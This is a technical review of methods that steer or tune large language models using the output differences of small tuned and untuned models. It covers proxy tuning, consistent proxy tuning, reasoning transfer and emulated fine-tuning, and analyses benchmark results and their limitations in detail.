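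*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, a more recent paper, steered Llama 3.1 8B with the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo 2 1B, a model from another developer. On GSM, Llama alone scored 55.3%, the tuned OLMo model 51.9% and the combination 76.6%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the scores were 27.8%, 35.2% and 59.5%. Both times, the combination beat the better of the two models by more than 20 points. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended requests, the combination and the tuned OLMo model both scored 33.5%, so adding Llama did not raise the score. The paper gives no scores for a directly tuned Llama 3.1 8B, so its results don't show how much of the gain from full fine-tuning the method recovers.

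In that experiment, an 8B base model scored 55% on GSM with five worked examples in the prompt. The 10% that Llama 2 70B scored without examples therefore probably reflects the prompt more than the model's arithmetic, and the gaps in the original experiments are measured from a very low baseline.

Small models can also steer a single behavior in a much larger model. In *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025), a 3B model did as well as a 7B model at adjusting how much a 72B model relies on the text in its prompt.

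### Training the small model through the combination

Consistent proxy tuning trains S⁺ on the combined output of the three models. In *CPT*, the loss for a training example whose correct next token is *y* is

$$-\log\, \mathrm{softmax}\left[S^+ + w\,(L - S^-)\right]_y$$

Here *w* sets the weight of the two frozen models. At *w* = 1, the expression in brackets is the steering rule at its default strength, and at *w* = 0, the loss is the ordinary one for S⁺ alone. S⁺ starts as a copy of S⁻, so at *w* = 1 the two initially cancel and training begins from the large model's own predictions. S⁺ then has to learn only what the large model gets wrong.

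Training S⁺ through the combination prevents the overshoot in the earlier example, where a word begins 90% of the training examples but the large model, steered by a small model trained alone, gave it a probability of 97%. S⁺ now stops at 72%, the value at which the three models combined give 90%.

*CPT* reports average accuracy over six language tasks, with Llama 2 7B as the small model and 13B as the large one. The untuned 13B model scored 54.9%, ordinary proxy tuning 70.6%, consistent proxy tuning 73.0% and LoRA on the 13B model 76.5%. Ordinary proxy tuning therefore closed 73% of the gap between the untuned and LoRA-tuned 13B models, and consistent proxy tuning closed 84%. The 7B model tuned alone also scored 70.6%, so ordinary proxy tuning gained nothing from the larger model on average. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ordinary proxy tuning scored 50.2%, below the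 untuned 13B model's 53.9%. Consistent proxy tuning, which trains the small model through the combination, scored 55.9%, far below LoRA's 66.2%. It also improved image classifiers, but only by about one point.

*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* replaces the large model with a Gaussian process during most of the training, which cuts the queries to about 1.5% of what consistent proxy tuning needs. The Gaussian process learns from a small, varied subset of the training examples, chosen by skipping any example that is close to one already chosen, either in its text or in the small untuned model's scores for it. The finished system still uses the large model to answer questions.

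The paper compares the methods on 11 tasks, such as classifying news articles and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each figure below is an average over the tasks.

| Small and large model | Small tuned | Large untuned | Ordinary proxy tuning | Consistent proxy tuning | With Gaussian process | Large tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 85.3% | 55.9% | 84.9% | 86.4% | 86.9% | 88.6% |
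| Mistral 7B, versions 0.1 and 0.2 | 87.5% | 77.2% | 81.9% | 86.8% | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 14B | 90.8% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 91.8% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B and 32B | 90.8% | 79.3% | 87.5% | 92.8% | 92.5% | 94.1% |

Ordinary proxy tuning was worse than the small tuned model in every row. With Qwen3 it was slightly worse than the untuned 14B model, so the gap closed was −11%. Consistent proxy tuning closed 90% of the same gap, and the Gaussian process version closed 94%. The untuned 8B model scored 85.6% on these tasks, a little higher than the untuned 14B model. Ordinary proxy tuning probably failed with Qwen3 because the larger model had no advantage to contribute and the difference L − S⁻ was mostly noise. S⁺ can learn to compensate for such noise if that noise is present during training.

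Both models in the Mistral row have 7 billion weights, so that row does not test transfer from a small model to a larger one. Every task in the table has a one-token answer, such as an option letter or "Yes", so the results give little evidence about long responses, where errors can build up.

The results were different when training data was scarce, with 100 to 12,000 examples per task. Llama 2 7B tuned alone averaged 66.6%, ordinary proxy tuning with the 13B model 72.5% and the Gaussian process version 72.9%. This fits the explanation for the code results. A small model tuned on few examples has not specialised much, so it still benefits from the larger model's pretraining, and how S⁺ was trained matters less.

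On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the method worked well even when its Gaussian process had the large model's answers to only two of the 8,551 training sentences. Two answers cannot show much of what a 13B model knows about grammar, but they may show its general leanings, such as a tendency to answer "Yes" too often. Correcting for those may be most of what S⁺ needs to learn on a task with two possible answers.

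The researchers also tested Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, a commercial model they could reach only through its interface, which returned the five most likely tokens. On RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen-Plus alone got 250 of 275 questions right. Adding a small model of 14 billion weights, trained through the combination with only 31 queries to Qwen-Plus, raised this to 257. That small model alone got 254, and Qwen-Plus with ten worked examples in its prompt got 252. With a small model of 1.7 billion weights, the gain was one question.

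## Moving trained reasoning from small models to large ones

In the earlier tests, much of what steering transferred was short or local, such as answering directly instead of rambling, or putting four hash marks before a result. Models trained for reasoning behave in ways that extend over much more text. They write out an attempt at a problem, check it, go back when they find a wrong step, and try another way, sometimes several times before answering.

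Trained reasoning is harder to transfer than a style. When the small pair raises the probability of "Wait" or "check", the large model still has to find the mistake. The small models also have to keep giving sensible scores on a solution that neither could have written. Longer solutions also give steering more chances to fail. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining a solution at each token, it would ruin about 5% of 500-token solutions and 55% of 8,000-token ones.

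Zhang and colleagues describe a problem that the steered model failed to solve because of one mistake. Two players take turns removing one or four counters from a stack, and whoever takes the last one wins. The task is to count the stack sizes up to 2,024 for which the second player can force a win. The model correctly worked out that the player to move wins with 21 counters, but then listed 21 among the sizes where that player loses. This hid the repeating pattern in the list, so the model went back to working through the sizes one at a time and never reached 2,024.

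### Mathematics with pairs trained by reinforcement learning

Ouyang and colleagues used the steering rule with α = 1 on Qwen2.5 base models. The tuned small models came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection whose developers applied reinforcement learning to base models without supervised fine-tuning first. The collection also has a tuned 32-billion-weight (32B) model, whose results show what direct training achieves.

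The tests range from GSM's arithmetic word problems to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a hard American school competition. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Every model except the base model made 32 attempts at each problem.

| Test | 32B base | With 1.5B pair | With 7B pair | With 14B pair | Tuned 14B alone | Tuned 32B | Gap closed, 14B pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 68.6 | 73.7 | 79.0 | 80.7 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 95% |
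| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 12.5 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 14.4 | 27.6 | 62% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5 | 54.7 | 58.4 | 65.2 | 58.7 | 69.6 | 74% |
| Minerva | 21.0 | 25.1 | 32.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 105% |
| OlympiadBench | 33.1 | 36.7 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 | 44.9 | 88% |
| GSM | 93.1 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 95.3 | 94.6 | 95.7 | 85% |

Larger pairs helped more on every test, and they also cost more to run:

| Pair | Added computation per token | Average gap closed |
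|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 9% | 27% |
| 7B | 44% | 63% |
| 14B | 88% | 85% |

The 27% figure uses a corrected recovery rate for Minerva, a set of undergraduate science problems. The paper reports 84.1%, but the rate calculated from its scores is 32.5%.

The 1.5B results probably understate what a pair that small can do. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the pair's smaller gains to a mismatch between the prompt used to train the tuned model and the one they used for steering. The tuned model's developers had trained it with a simpler prompt because models that small struggle with a chat template and an instruction to box the answer.

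The tuned 14B model alone would close about 65% of the gap, so adding the 32B model to it gains about 20 points. The 32B model steered with the 7B pair does no better on average than the tuned 14B model alone, and it needs more than three times the computation per token. However, steering with the 7B pair avoids reinforcement learning on any model larger than 7B. A developer who expects heavy use would probably do better to train the 14B model, and one with a small training budget might prefer to steer.

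The gaps are uncertain because the base models used greedy decoding, while all the others sampled at temperature 1. On AIME 2024, the base model's 3.3% is one problem out of 30. Zhang and colleagues measured the same model at 14.6% on that contest, using a different prompt and a sampling temperature of 0.6. From that starting point, the 14B pair would have closed only 28% of the gap, not 62%. The 28% is only a rough guide because it combines results from different set-ups. Still, the recovery rate on the hardest test clearly depends a lot on how the base model is prompted and decoded.

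These experiments are also a weak test of long reasoning because the solutions were fairly short. With the 14B pair, the steered model averaged about 590 tokens per solution on MATH500 and 1,160 on AIME 2024, where the base model averaged 1,450. The kind of reasoning did transfer, since Ouyang and colleagues found that steering raised the frequency of words associated with checking, backtracking and trying alternatives, bringing it closer to the tuned 32B model's.

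Steering Llama 3.1 70B with an 8B pair raised accuracy from 56.1% to 82.2% on GSM and from 26.2% to 33.1% on MATH500, but only from 0% to 2.8% on AIME 2024. The small model's reinforcement learning had used problems like those in GSM and MATH, which may explain why the gains were largest there. There was no directly tuned 70B model for comparison, so it is unclear how close steering came to direct tuning. On three programming tests, steering a 14B model with a 7B pair raised its average score from 62.1% to 66.5%.

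### Longer reasoning from a 1.5B guide

Zhang and colleagues call their version of the method ThinkLogit. They steered Qwen2.5-32B with a much smaller pair of models and allowed up to 8,192 tokens per solution. The untuned model is a 1.5B mathematics model. The tuned model, which they call the guide, is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Its developers made it from the untuned model by supervised fine-tuning on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model.

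The scores below are averages over eight attempts per problem. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and the LiveCodeBench set has 200 programming problems. The last two columns show 32B models trained with supervised fine-tuning, s1.1 on about 1,000 examples and R1-Distill on about 800,000.

| Test | Guide alone | 32B base | Steered | Steered, guide retrained with DPO | s1.1-32B | R1-Distill-32B |
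|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 32.9 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 21.7 | 25.4 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 70.0 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 58.5 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 42.4 | 51.9 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 52.4 | 58.0 | 75.4 |

Steering raised the average from 35.0% to 42.5%, the 21.5% relative gain the paper reports. This closed 45% of the gap to s1.1-32B and 30% of the gap to R1-Distill-32B. The steered model beat both of its parts on all six tests, but on AIME 2025 its lead over the guide alone was 0.4 points, or one attempt in 240.

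Retraining the guide with DPO, on pairs that mix its solutions with the large model's, raised the relative gain to 24.2%. The preferred solutions had to come from both models. On AMC 2023, the score fell to 57.2% when they came only from the guide and to 51.9% when they came only from the large model. Supervised fine-tuning of the guide on the large model's correct solutions lowered it further, to 44.7%, well below the unguided 32B model. The large model's solutions are short, so this training probably erased the long reasoning that made the guide useful.

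Longer answers alone are not enough to improve accuracy. As a comparison, the researchers kept an instruction-tuned 32B model writing by replacing its end-of-text marker with a word such as "Wait". Forcing more tokens brought no further gain in accuracy, and the model often restated the same conclusion. Putting one long worked solution in the prompt also lengthened the answers but made them less accurate. The steered model used its extra length better. In one problem about a cubic polynomial, the guide answered 100 and the large model answered 55, both wrong. The steered model started writing a computer program, abandoned it, questioned its algebra several times and reached the correct answer, 15.

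Because the main guide learned by imitation, its results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. The researchers therefore tried two guides trained by reinforcement learning. The first, trained on a single example, raised Qwen2.5-32B from 14.6% to 17.5% on AIME 2024 and from 8.3% to 11.2% on AIME 2025. The second, DeepScaleR-1.5B, raised R1-Distill-32B from 45.8% to 47.5% and from 35.0% to 37.9% on the same tests. In both cases the steered model beat both the guide and the large model, but each gain is four to seven attempts out of 240. The paper does not include a 32B model trained directly with the same reinforcement learning.

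A larger guide helped far more. With R1-Distill-7B in place of the 1.5B model, the steered 32B model scored 35.8% on AIME 2024 and 69.9% on AMC 2023, closing about two thirds of the gap to R1-Distill-32B on each. This agrees with the size trend Ouyang and colleagues found. Guides can also steer models from other families once the two models' vocabularies are matched.

### Problems with images

In *ProxyThinker*, Xiao, Koo and colleagues (2025) applied the rule to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, diagrams and charts. They set α to 0.5 and used greedy decoding.

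Their first experiment compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning more directly than the ones above. They tuned a 2B model in both ways on the same 15,000 spatial questions, then steered a 7B model with each tuned version. On CV-Bench, which tests counting, depth, distance and spatial relations, the untuned 2B model scored 25.1%. Supervised fine-tuning raised its score to 61.0% and reinforcement learning to 58.4%. The model trained by reinforcement learning was still the better guide, raising the 7B model's score from 62.7% to 66.3%, while the supervised guide lowered it slightly to 62.5%. Tuning the 7B model directly with supervised examples gave 63.4%.

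The supervised fine-tuned small model was therefore a worse guide than the one trained with reinforcement learning, even though it performed better on its own. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning makes a change that larger models can use, while supervised fine-tuning mostly teaches the small model things the larger one can already do. But this is a single comparison on one test, and both guides made the 7B model worse at spatial relations, by 2.8 points for reinforcement learning and 6.6 for supervised fine-tuning.

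The larger experiments steered instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models with 7B reasoning models. VL-Rethinker is the most useful case because its developers also trained 32B and 72B versions, which can be compared directly with the steered models.

| Test | 32B | 32B steered | 32B tuned | 72B | 72B steered | 72B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 74.7 | 78.1 | 78.8 | 74.8 | 78.1 | 80.3 |
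| MathVerse | 53.8 | 55.1 | 56.9 | 55.1 | 58.6 | 61.7 |
| MathVision | 38.4 | 39.2 | 40.5 | 38.1 | 39.5 | 43.9 |
| MMMU | 67.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 68.8 |
| R1-Onevision-Bench | 49.4 | 52.5 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 54.4 | 57.9 |

Steering raised the average score on the five tests by 1.6 points at 32B, compared with 1.8 for direct training. At 72B it added 2.2 points, compared with 4.9. As in the instruction experiments, steering recovered a smaller share of the gain from direct training when that gain was larger. Steering did not help significantly on MMMU, an exam that depends heavily on knowledge, but direct training hardly helped there either and lowered the score at 32B.

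The results for another guide, OpenVLThinker-7B, are hard to interpret. It scored 25.3% on MathVision, only 0.2 points above the model it was tuned from, yet it raised the 32B model's score from 38.4% to 40.8%, slightly above that of the directly tuned 32B model. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the guide transferred a way of reasoning, since tuning had barely improved its own accuracy. But the same guide lowered the 72B model's score on the same test by 1.9 points.

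Steering added little time. With the models running in parallel on eight GPUs, a test run with the steered 32B model took 501 seconds, compared with 451 for the tuned 32B model. The older method, which ran the models one after another, took more than five hours.

### Training on the small pair's signal

Steering adds computation to every token the model generates. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the small pair's log-ratio as a reward for training the larger model. The larger model writes solutions, and at each position the training raises the probability of tokens that reinforcement learning made more likely in the small model and lowers the probability of those it made less likely. A penalty keeps the larger model close to where it started. In its ideal form, this objective has the same solution as the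 whole-response version of the steering formula, with α equal to one over the penalty's weight. Unlike steering, this method needs access to the larger model's weights.

Adding the logit difference between a 1.5B model tuned by reinforcement learning and its untuned version raised R1-Distill-7B from 56.7% to 63.1% on AIME 2024 and from 40.5% to 48.8% on AIME 2025. The small tuned model scored only 51.3% on AIME 2024. When Feng and colleagues instead trained the 7B model to imitate the small tuned model, its score fell to about 50%. Subtracting the untuned model's logits matters a great deal when the large model is already better than the small one, because imitating the small model also copies its limits.

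In their tests of response length, training on the first 2,000 tokens of each response gave 48.8% on competition problems, while training on 6,000 tokens gave 45.6%, even though training on more tokens moved the model further towards the small tuned model. Their explanation is that, late in a long response, the text no longer resembles anything the small models would write, so the log-ratio is large but unreliable. Steering uses the log-ratio at every position, so it would probably have the same problem, which may help explain why long reasoning is difficult to steer.

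Feng and colleagues' main experiments do not include steering as a baseline, but their scores raise the possibility that the 32B model in ThinkLogit added little to its 7B guide. In their tests, R1-Distill-7B alone scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, while Zhang and colleagues' 32B model steered with it scored 35.8%. Much of the difference comes from the test set-up, since R1-Distill-1.5B also scored higher in Feng and colleagues' tests (28.5% against 16.2%). Still, Zhang and colleagues do not report the 7B guide's own score beside the steered one, so their results do not rule this out.

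### Does reinforcement learning only activate existing abilities?

Ouyang et al. and Xiao et al. explain their results with the popular view that reinforcement learning makes a model use ways of reasoning it already had, without giving it fundamentally new knowledge or skills. In the strong form of this view, a base model can already solve every problem that its tuned version can, only less often. A small pair could then replace training the large model, because it would only have to make the right words more likely at the right moments.

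Successful transfer is weaker evidence for this view than it seems, because the tuned small model has skills of its own. The tuned 14B model alone closed 65% of the 32B model's gap, and the steered 32B model closed 85%, so only the additional 20 points clearly needed the 32B model. Guides that were weaker than the model they steered, such as the one trained on a single example, provide better evidence, but the gains from steering with them were small.

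Other researchers have tested the claim by intervening on a base model alone. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model can nearly match the version trained by reinforcement learning if researchers choose the first two tokens of its answer. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), openings such as "Alright" recover much of the gain for Qwen3 models. If such a short opening can do this, the base model must already have largely had the ability to reason.

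*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM problems that a 1.5B model, using greedy decoding, solved after reinforcement learning but not before. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of its samples were correct. Training had made the model reliably solve problems it could already solve occasionally. However, these are grade-school problems, and longer training on the same kind of task did bring what the paper calls modest genuine improvements in reasoning.

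*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* shows the same pattern weakening as problems get harder. On GSM, adding its reasoning vectors to a 32B base model closed 94% of the gap to the version trained by reinforcement learning, but they closed only 60% on MATH500 and 49% on another set of competition problems. With a 0.5B model, the vectors closed at least 83% of the gap on all three. On average, they closed about 76% of the gap to models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% of the gap to models trained by supervised imitation, which agrees with Xiao and colleagues' comparison of the two kinds of guide. These experiments ran the tuned model alongside the base model to decide when to add each vector, so they do not show that the base model could close the gap by itself.

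Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a base model to be able to solve a problem. Because a base model gives every possible solution some probability, researchers have to limit the number of attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), if training raises the score for one attempt but not for many, it has mostly moved probability towards solutions that the base model could already produce. If the trained model solves problems that the base model failed in the same large number of attempts, training has widened the range of problems the model can solve.

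Steered models do fairly well on this measure. Ouyang and colleagues found that the 32B model steered by the 14B pair matched or beat the tuned 32B model on all six tests when the models had up to 32 attempts. On visual problems, Xiao and colleagues found that the steered model was best with one attempt, but the untouched 32B model overtook it as the number of attempts grew.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues against the strong form. It claims that reinforcement learning improves simple steps that a model can already sometimes do, and that chains of these steps then form solutions the base model lacked. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time before training, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 90% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time.

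The transfer results on the hardest problems also count against the strong form. On AIME 2024, Ouyang and colleagues' best correction left 38% of the gap to direct training unclosed by their own scores. The true share may be larger, because the same base model scored higher in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Successful steering can show that the large model had an ability, but the remaining gap does not show that one was missing, because a weak signal from the small pair would leave a gap even if the large model had all the necessary abilities.

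How developers run reinforcement learning may determine whether it gives a model abilities that the base model lacks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* points out that ordinary training rewards only correct solutions that the model produces, so the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. The paper argues that a curriculum can overcome this limit. A small tuned model and its untuned version could pass such an ability on to a large model only if the small model had gained it during tuning.

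## Separating what larger pretraining adds from what larger fine-tuning adds

Llama 2 70B Chat gives better answers than Llama 2 7B Chat, but comparing them doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from pretraining a larger model and how much from fine-tuning one, because the larger model was used at both stages. Mitchell and colleagues separated the two stages with emulated fine-tuning, which can combine a base model of one size with the effect of fine-tuning measured on a model of another size.

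### Mixing two sizes

Let L⁺ be the tuned version of the large model L. Up-scaling is the usual steering rule, L + (S⁺ − S⁻), which combines large pretraining with the effect of tuning a small model. Down-scaling swaps the sizes and uses S⁻ + (L⁺ − L), which combines small pretraining with the effect of tuning a large model. Down-scaling has little practical use, since anyone who can run it already has L⁺, which takes less computation. Its purpose is to complete the comparison:

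| | Tuning effect from small models | Tuning effect from large models |
|---|---|---|
| Small base model | Small tuned model (S⁺) | Down-scaled model |
| Large base model | Up-scaled model | Large tuned model (L⁺) |

In the example about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, up-scaling gave Paris 73% and Boston 14%. For down-scaling, suppose that tuning the large model took Paris from 30% to 78%, Boston from 5% to 13% and 1955 from 60% to 4%, and left "The" at 5%. Both cities became 2.6 times as likely, so tuning taught the large model to answer with a place but did not affect its choice between the cities. The small base model gave each city 20%. Multiplying its probabilities by the ratios from tuning the large model and normalising gives Paris and Boston 44% each, so the down-scaled model favours the right kind of answer but not the correct city.

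Up-scaling adds L − S⁻ to the small tuned model's logits, and down-scaling adds (L⁺ − L) − (S⁺ − S⁻). These two changes sum to L⁺ − S⁺, the full difference between the tuned models' logits. The gains in test scores do not add up in the same way, because the same change in logits can correct an answer at one position and have no effect at another. If up-scaling closes 70% of a gap in scores, down-scaling may close more or less than 30%.

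### The 2023 experiment

Mitchell and colleagues used three model families, with sizes given in billions of weights.

| Family | Base models | Tuned models | Method of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 7B, 65B | Vicuna 7B, 33B | Supervised, on conversations shared from ChatGPT |
| Llama 2 | 7B, 70B | Chat 7B, 70B | Supervised, then RLHF |
| Falcon | 7B, 180B | Instruct or Chat 7B, 180B | Supervised, on conversations between people and chatbots |

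In each family, the small tuned model, the large tuned model and the two mixtures answered the same 512 prompts. Of these, 256 were everyday conversations from Anthropic-HH and 256 were more pointed factual questions from ELI5, the Reddit forum for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted factual errors and scored helpfulness, as it did in the test of the safeguard against unlikely tokens.

The researchers normalised the scores so that the small tuned model scored 0 and the large tuned model scored 1. This scale is stricter than the gap closed, which sets 0 at the untuned large model.

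Averaged over the families and both sets of prompts, up-scaling captured nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy and improved helpfulness by less. Down-scaling mostly improved helpfulness. The same tendency appeared on both sets of prompts. The paper shows results for individual families in charts but gives no normalised figures for them in the text. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that larger pretraining mainly gives a model more knowledge, while larger fine-tuning mainly makes it better at doing what users ask.

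### Problems with the scores

Mitchell and colleagues checked GPT-4's fact-checking against paid human workers. They used 100 answers to ELI5 questions from the tuned Falcon 40B, which they chose because GPT-4 found an error in about half of its answers. GPT-4 and the workers agreed on whether an answer contained any error in 61% of cases, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then judged 30 of the disputed cases themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them, with a standard error of 7.8 points.

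If that rate held for all 39 disputes, GPT-4 was right in about 30 and the workers in about nine. GPT-4 would then be right on at most about 91 of the 100 answers and the workers on at most about 70, since GPT-4 and a worker can make the same mistake when they agree. GPT-4 was therefore probably the better fact-checker, but this conclusion depends on the researchers' judgement in the disputed cases and on answers from a single model. The researchers did not run a similar check on the helpfulness scores and relied instead on earlier studies of GPT-4 as a judge.

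A model's error count also depends on both what it knows and how readily it admits ignorance. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked models 6,000 hard factual questions and told them to answer only if confident. GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, got 39% right, and Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16%. Of the questions they did not get right, GPT-5 answered 81% incorrectly and Haiku 26%, so GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all the questions and Haiku on about 22%. Counting errors would make Haiku look more knowledgeable, although it gave fewer than half as many correct answers.

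This problem probably affects down-scaling more than up-scaling. The up-scaled model and the small tuned model share a tuning effect, so they are likely to be about equally cautious, and if the up-scaled model makes fewer errors, the reason is probably more knowledge. Down-scaling changes the tuning effect, so the down-scaled model can make fewer errors because the large tuned model learned to hedge more.

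*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) used web searches to check individual claims in answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights and from a few models in other families. It reports that larger models made fewer false claims at the start of an answer, but that their error rate then rose faster relative to its starting level. Part of a larger model's advantage may therefore disappear in long answers, and the share of the factuality gain that up-scaling captures could depend on answer length.

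Normalising also magnifies random error. Suppose the small tuned model made 0.40 errors per prompt, the large one 0.30 and the up-scaled one 0.33, so that the up-scaled model achieved 70% of the gain. If errors occur independently, a rate of about 0.3 errors per prompt over 256 prompts has a standard error of about 0.03, which shifts the 70% by roughly 30 points. Averaging over three model families and two sets of prompts reduces this uncertainty, but the results for a single family are much less certain.

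### Why a mixture differs from a model trained at two sizes

Up-scaling uses a small tuned model and its untuned version to estimate how fine-tuning would change a large model. No training run corresponds to this experiment's "large pretraining with small fine-tuning", because tuning a large model on less data or for fewer steps still changes the large model itself.

The measured effect of larger fine-tuning is therefore everything that up-scaling fails to recover, including emulation errors. If the up-scaled model is less helpful than L⁺, the large model may have learned more from tuning, or the small pair's correction may have been a poor fit for the large base model. Down-scaling raised helpfulness even on a small base model, which suggests that the large models did gain something from tuning that the small one did not.

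The large models' tuning effect can also carry knowledge from pretraining. Suppose tuning had raised the large model's probability for Paris from 30% to 90% and lowered Boston's from 5% to 3%, because it made the model's answers more decisive. These changes multiply the two probabilities by 3 and 0.6, so the down-scaled model would give Paris five times the probability of Boston, although the small base model gave them equal probability. The fact would then count as a gain from fine-tuning, even though the large model had learned it in pretraining.

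The largest Vicuna model has 33 billion weights, but up-scaling in that family used a 65B base model, so the up-scaled model could beat the large tuned one because of its size alone. For down-scaling, Mitchell and colleagues ran the 180B Falcon models at reduced numerical precision, which probably affected their output. They do not report whether the small and large models in either family were fine-tuned on the same conversations. If the models were not, different data could explain some of the apparent benefit of larger fine-tuning.

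*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) raises the same objection to comparing public models in general. It compared the internal workings of ten base models with those of their instruction-tuned versions and found that the direction of the changes depended on model family and size. Finding out which part of tuning caused a change required new training runs that held the base model and the data fixed while varying supervised fine-tuning and reward optimisation separately.

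### Later evidence on facts and helpfulness

Later work strongly supports the link between size and factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open-weight models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, on 1,400 increasingly obscure factual questions, such as when little-known institutions were founded. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of weights, which explained 91% of the variation in accuracy.

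The size comparison alone does not separate the two stages, because larger models usually have both larger pretraining and larger fine-tuning. Li's comparison over time is more informative. Among models of the same size, scores on the science questions of GPQA Diamond rose by about two points per month of release date, while factual accuracy rose by 0.13 points per month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Better training methods evidently improved reasoning at a given size without adding factual knowledge. Tuning still affects how much of its knowledge a model reveals, and by Li's estimate, refusals can lower the measured accuracy of heavily safety-tuned models by tens of points.

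Smith, Shock and colleagues (*Predictable Confabulations*, 2026) found a similar relationship with a different task. They asked 16 models from four families, with 1 to 405 billion weights, for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and checked whether the references existed. Model size and the amount of published research on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality, and 74% to 94% within a single family. Models of the same size from different families therefore differ in how much they recall, so size is only part of what pretraining contributes.

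The evidence on helpfulness is more mixed. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* steers Llama 3.1 8B with a 1B OLMo pair, which it describes as a way to separate the quality of a base model from that of its post-training. Its results agree with those of the 2023 experiment, since adding Llama to the small tuned model raised scores on arithmetic and a broad exam but not on open-ended requests.

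Liu and colleagues found a conflicting pattern with proxy-tuning. Their steered Llama 2 70B, the same combination as the up-scaled model, covered only about 30% of the difference between the 7B and 70B chat models on arithmetic and multiple choice, but 70% on open-ended requests. Larger pretraining apparently helped most on the measure closest to helpfulness. The tests differ, and the two chat models were already close on open-ended requests, which left little room for improvement. Still, how much credit goes to larger pretraining and how much to larger fine-tuning clearly depends on how researchers measure each quality.

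Fei and colleagues provide some evidence on how much larger fine-tuning could add. They looked at positions where tuning had changed what Llama 2 70B was likely to write. At about 70% of these, the 70B chat model's most likely next token was among the 7B chat model's top three. Tuning a small model therefore often produces nearly the same correction as tuning a large one, but at the remaining positions the small tuned model ranks the large one's top token lower.

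### Later evidence on reasoning

Pretraining and fine-tuning seem to depend on each other most in reasoning, which the 2023 experiment did not measure. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the two stages separately in small language models trained on chess. They pretrained the models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Models that predicted human games better after pretraining solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. The same pattern appeared in a 1B model trained on mathematics.

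Other results suggest that this interaction has a limit. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning helped most when pretraining had included a few difficult problems, and helped only modestly when pretraining had covered most of the difficult problems. Shen and colleagues likewise saw gains flatten when models were close to solving all the easier puzzles. Pretraining seems to make reinforcement learning more effective until little is left to learn, and a sum of two independent contributions cannot represent this.

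More pretraining can also mean a larger network or more relevant data. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared the two, starting from a 1B model pretrained on 50 billion tokens. Adding 10 billion tokens of math-heavy text made later reinforcement learning much more effective, but pretraining a 4B model on the original 50 billion tokens mainly gave a better starting point. We cannot tell from the 2023 comparison of small and large base models which kind of scaling matters.

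Pretraining also seems to limit what tuning can add. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can teach a model a basic skill it lacks after pretraining only if the tuning lasts about as long as pretraining did. But a base model's quality may not be visible before tuning. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the best scores after tuning rose steadily with the computation spent on pretraining, while the base models' scores often did not rise steadily across families. This supports Mitchell and colleagues' decision to add a tuning effect to each base model before judging it.

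In *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with the log-ratio between two other models as the reward. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 10 to 32 points when the two models differed because of reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, but changed by between −1 and +8 points when they differed mainly in size or generation.

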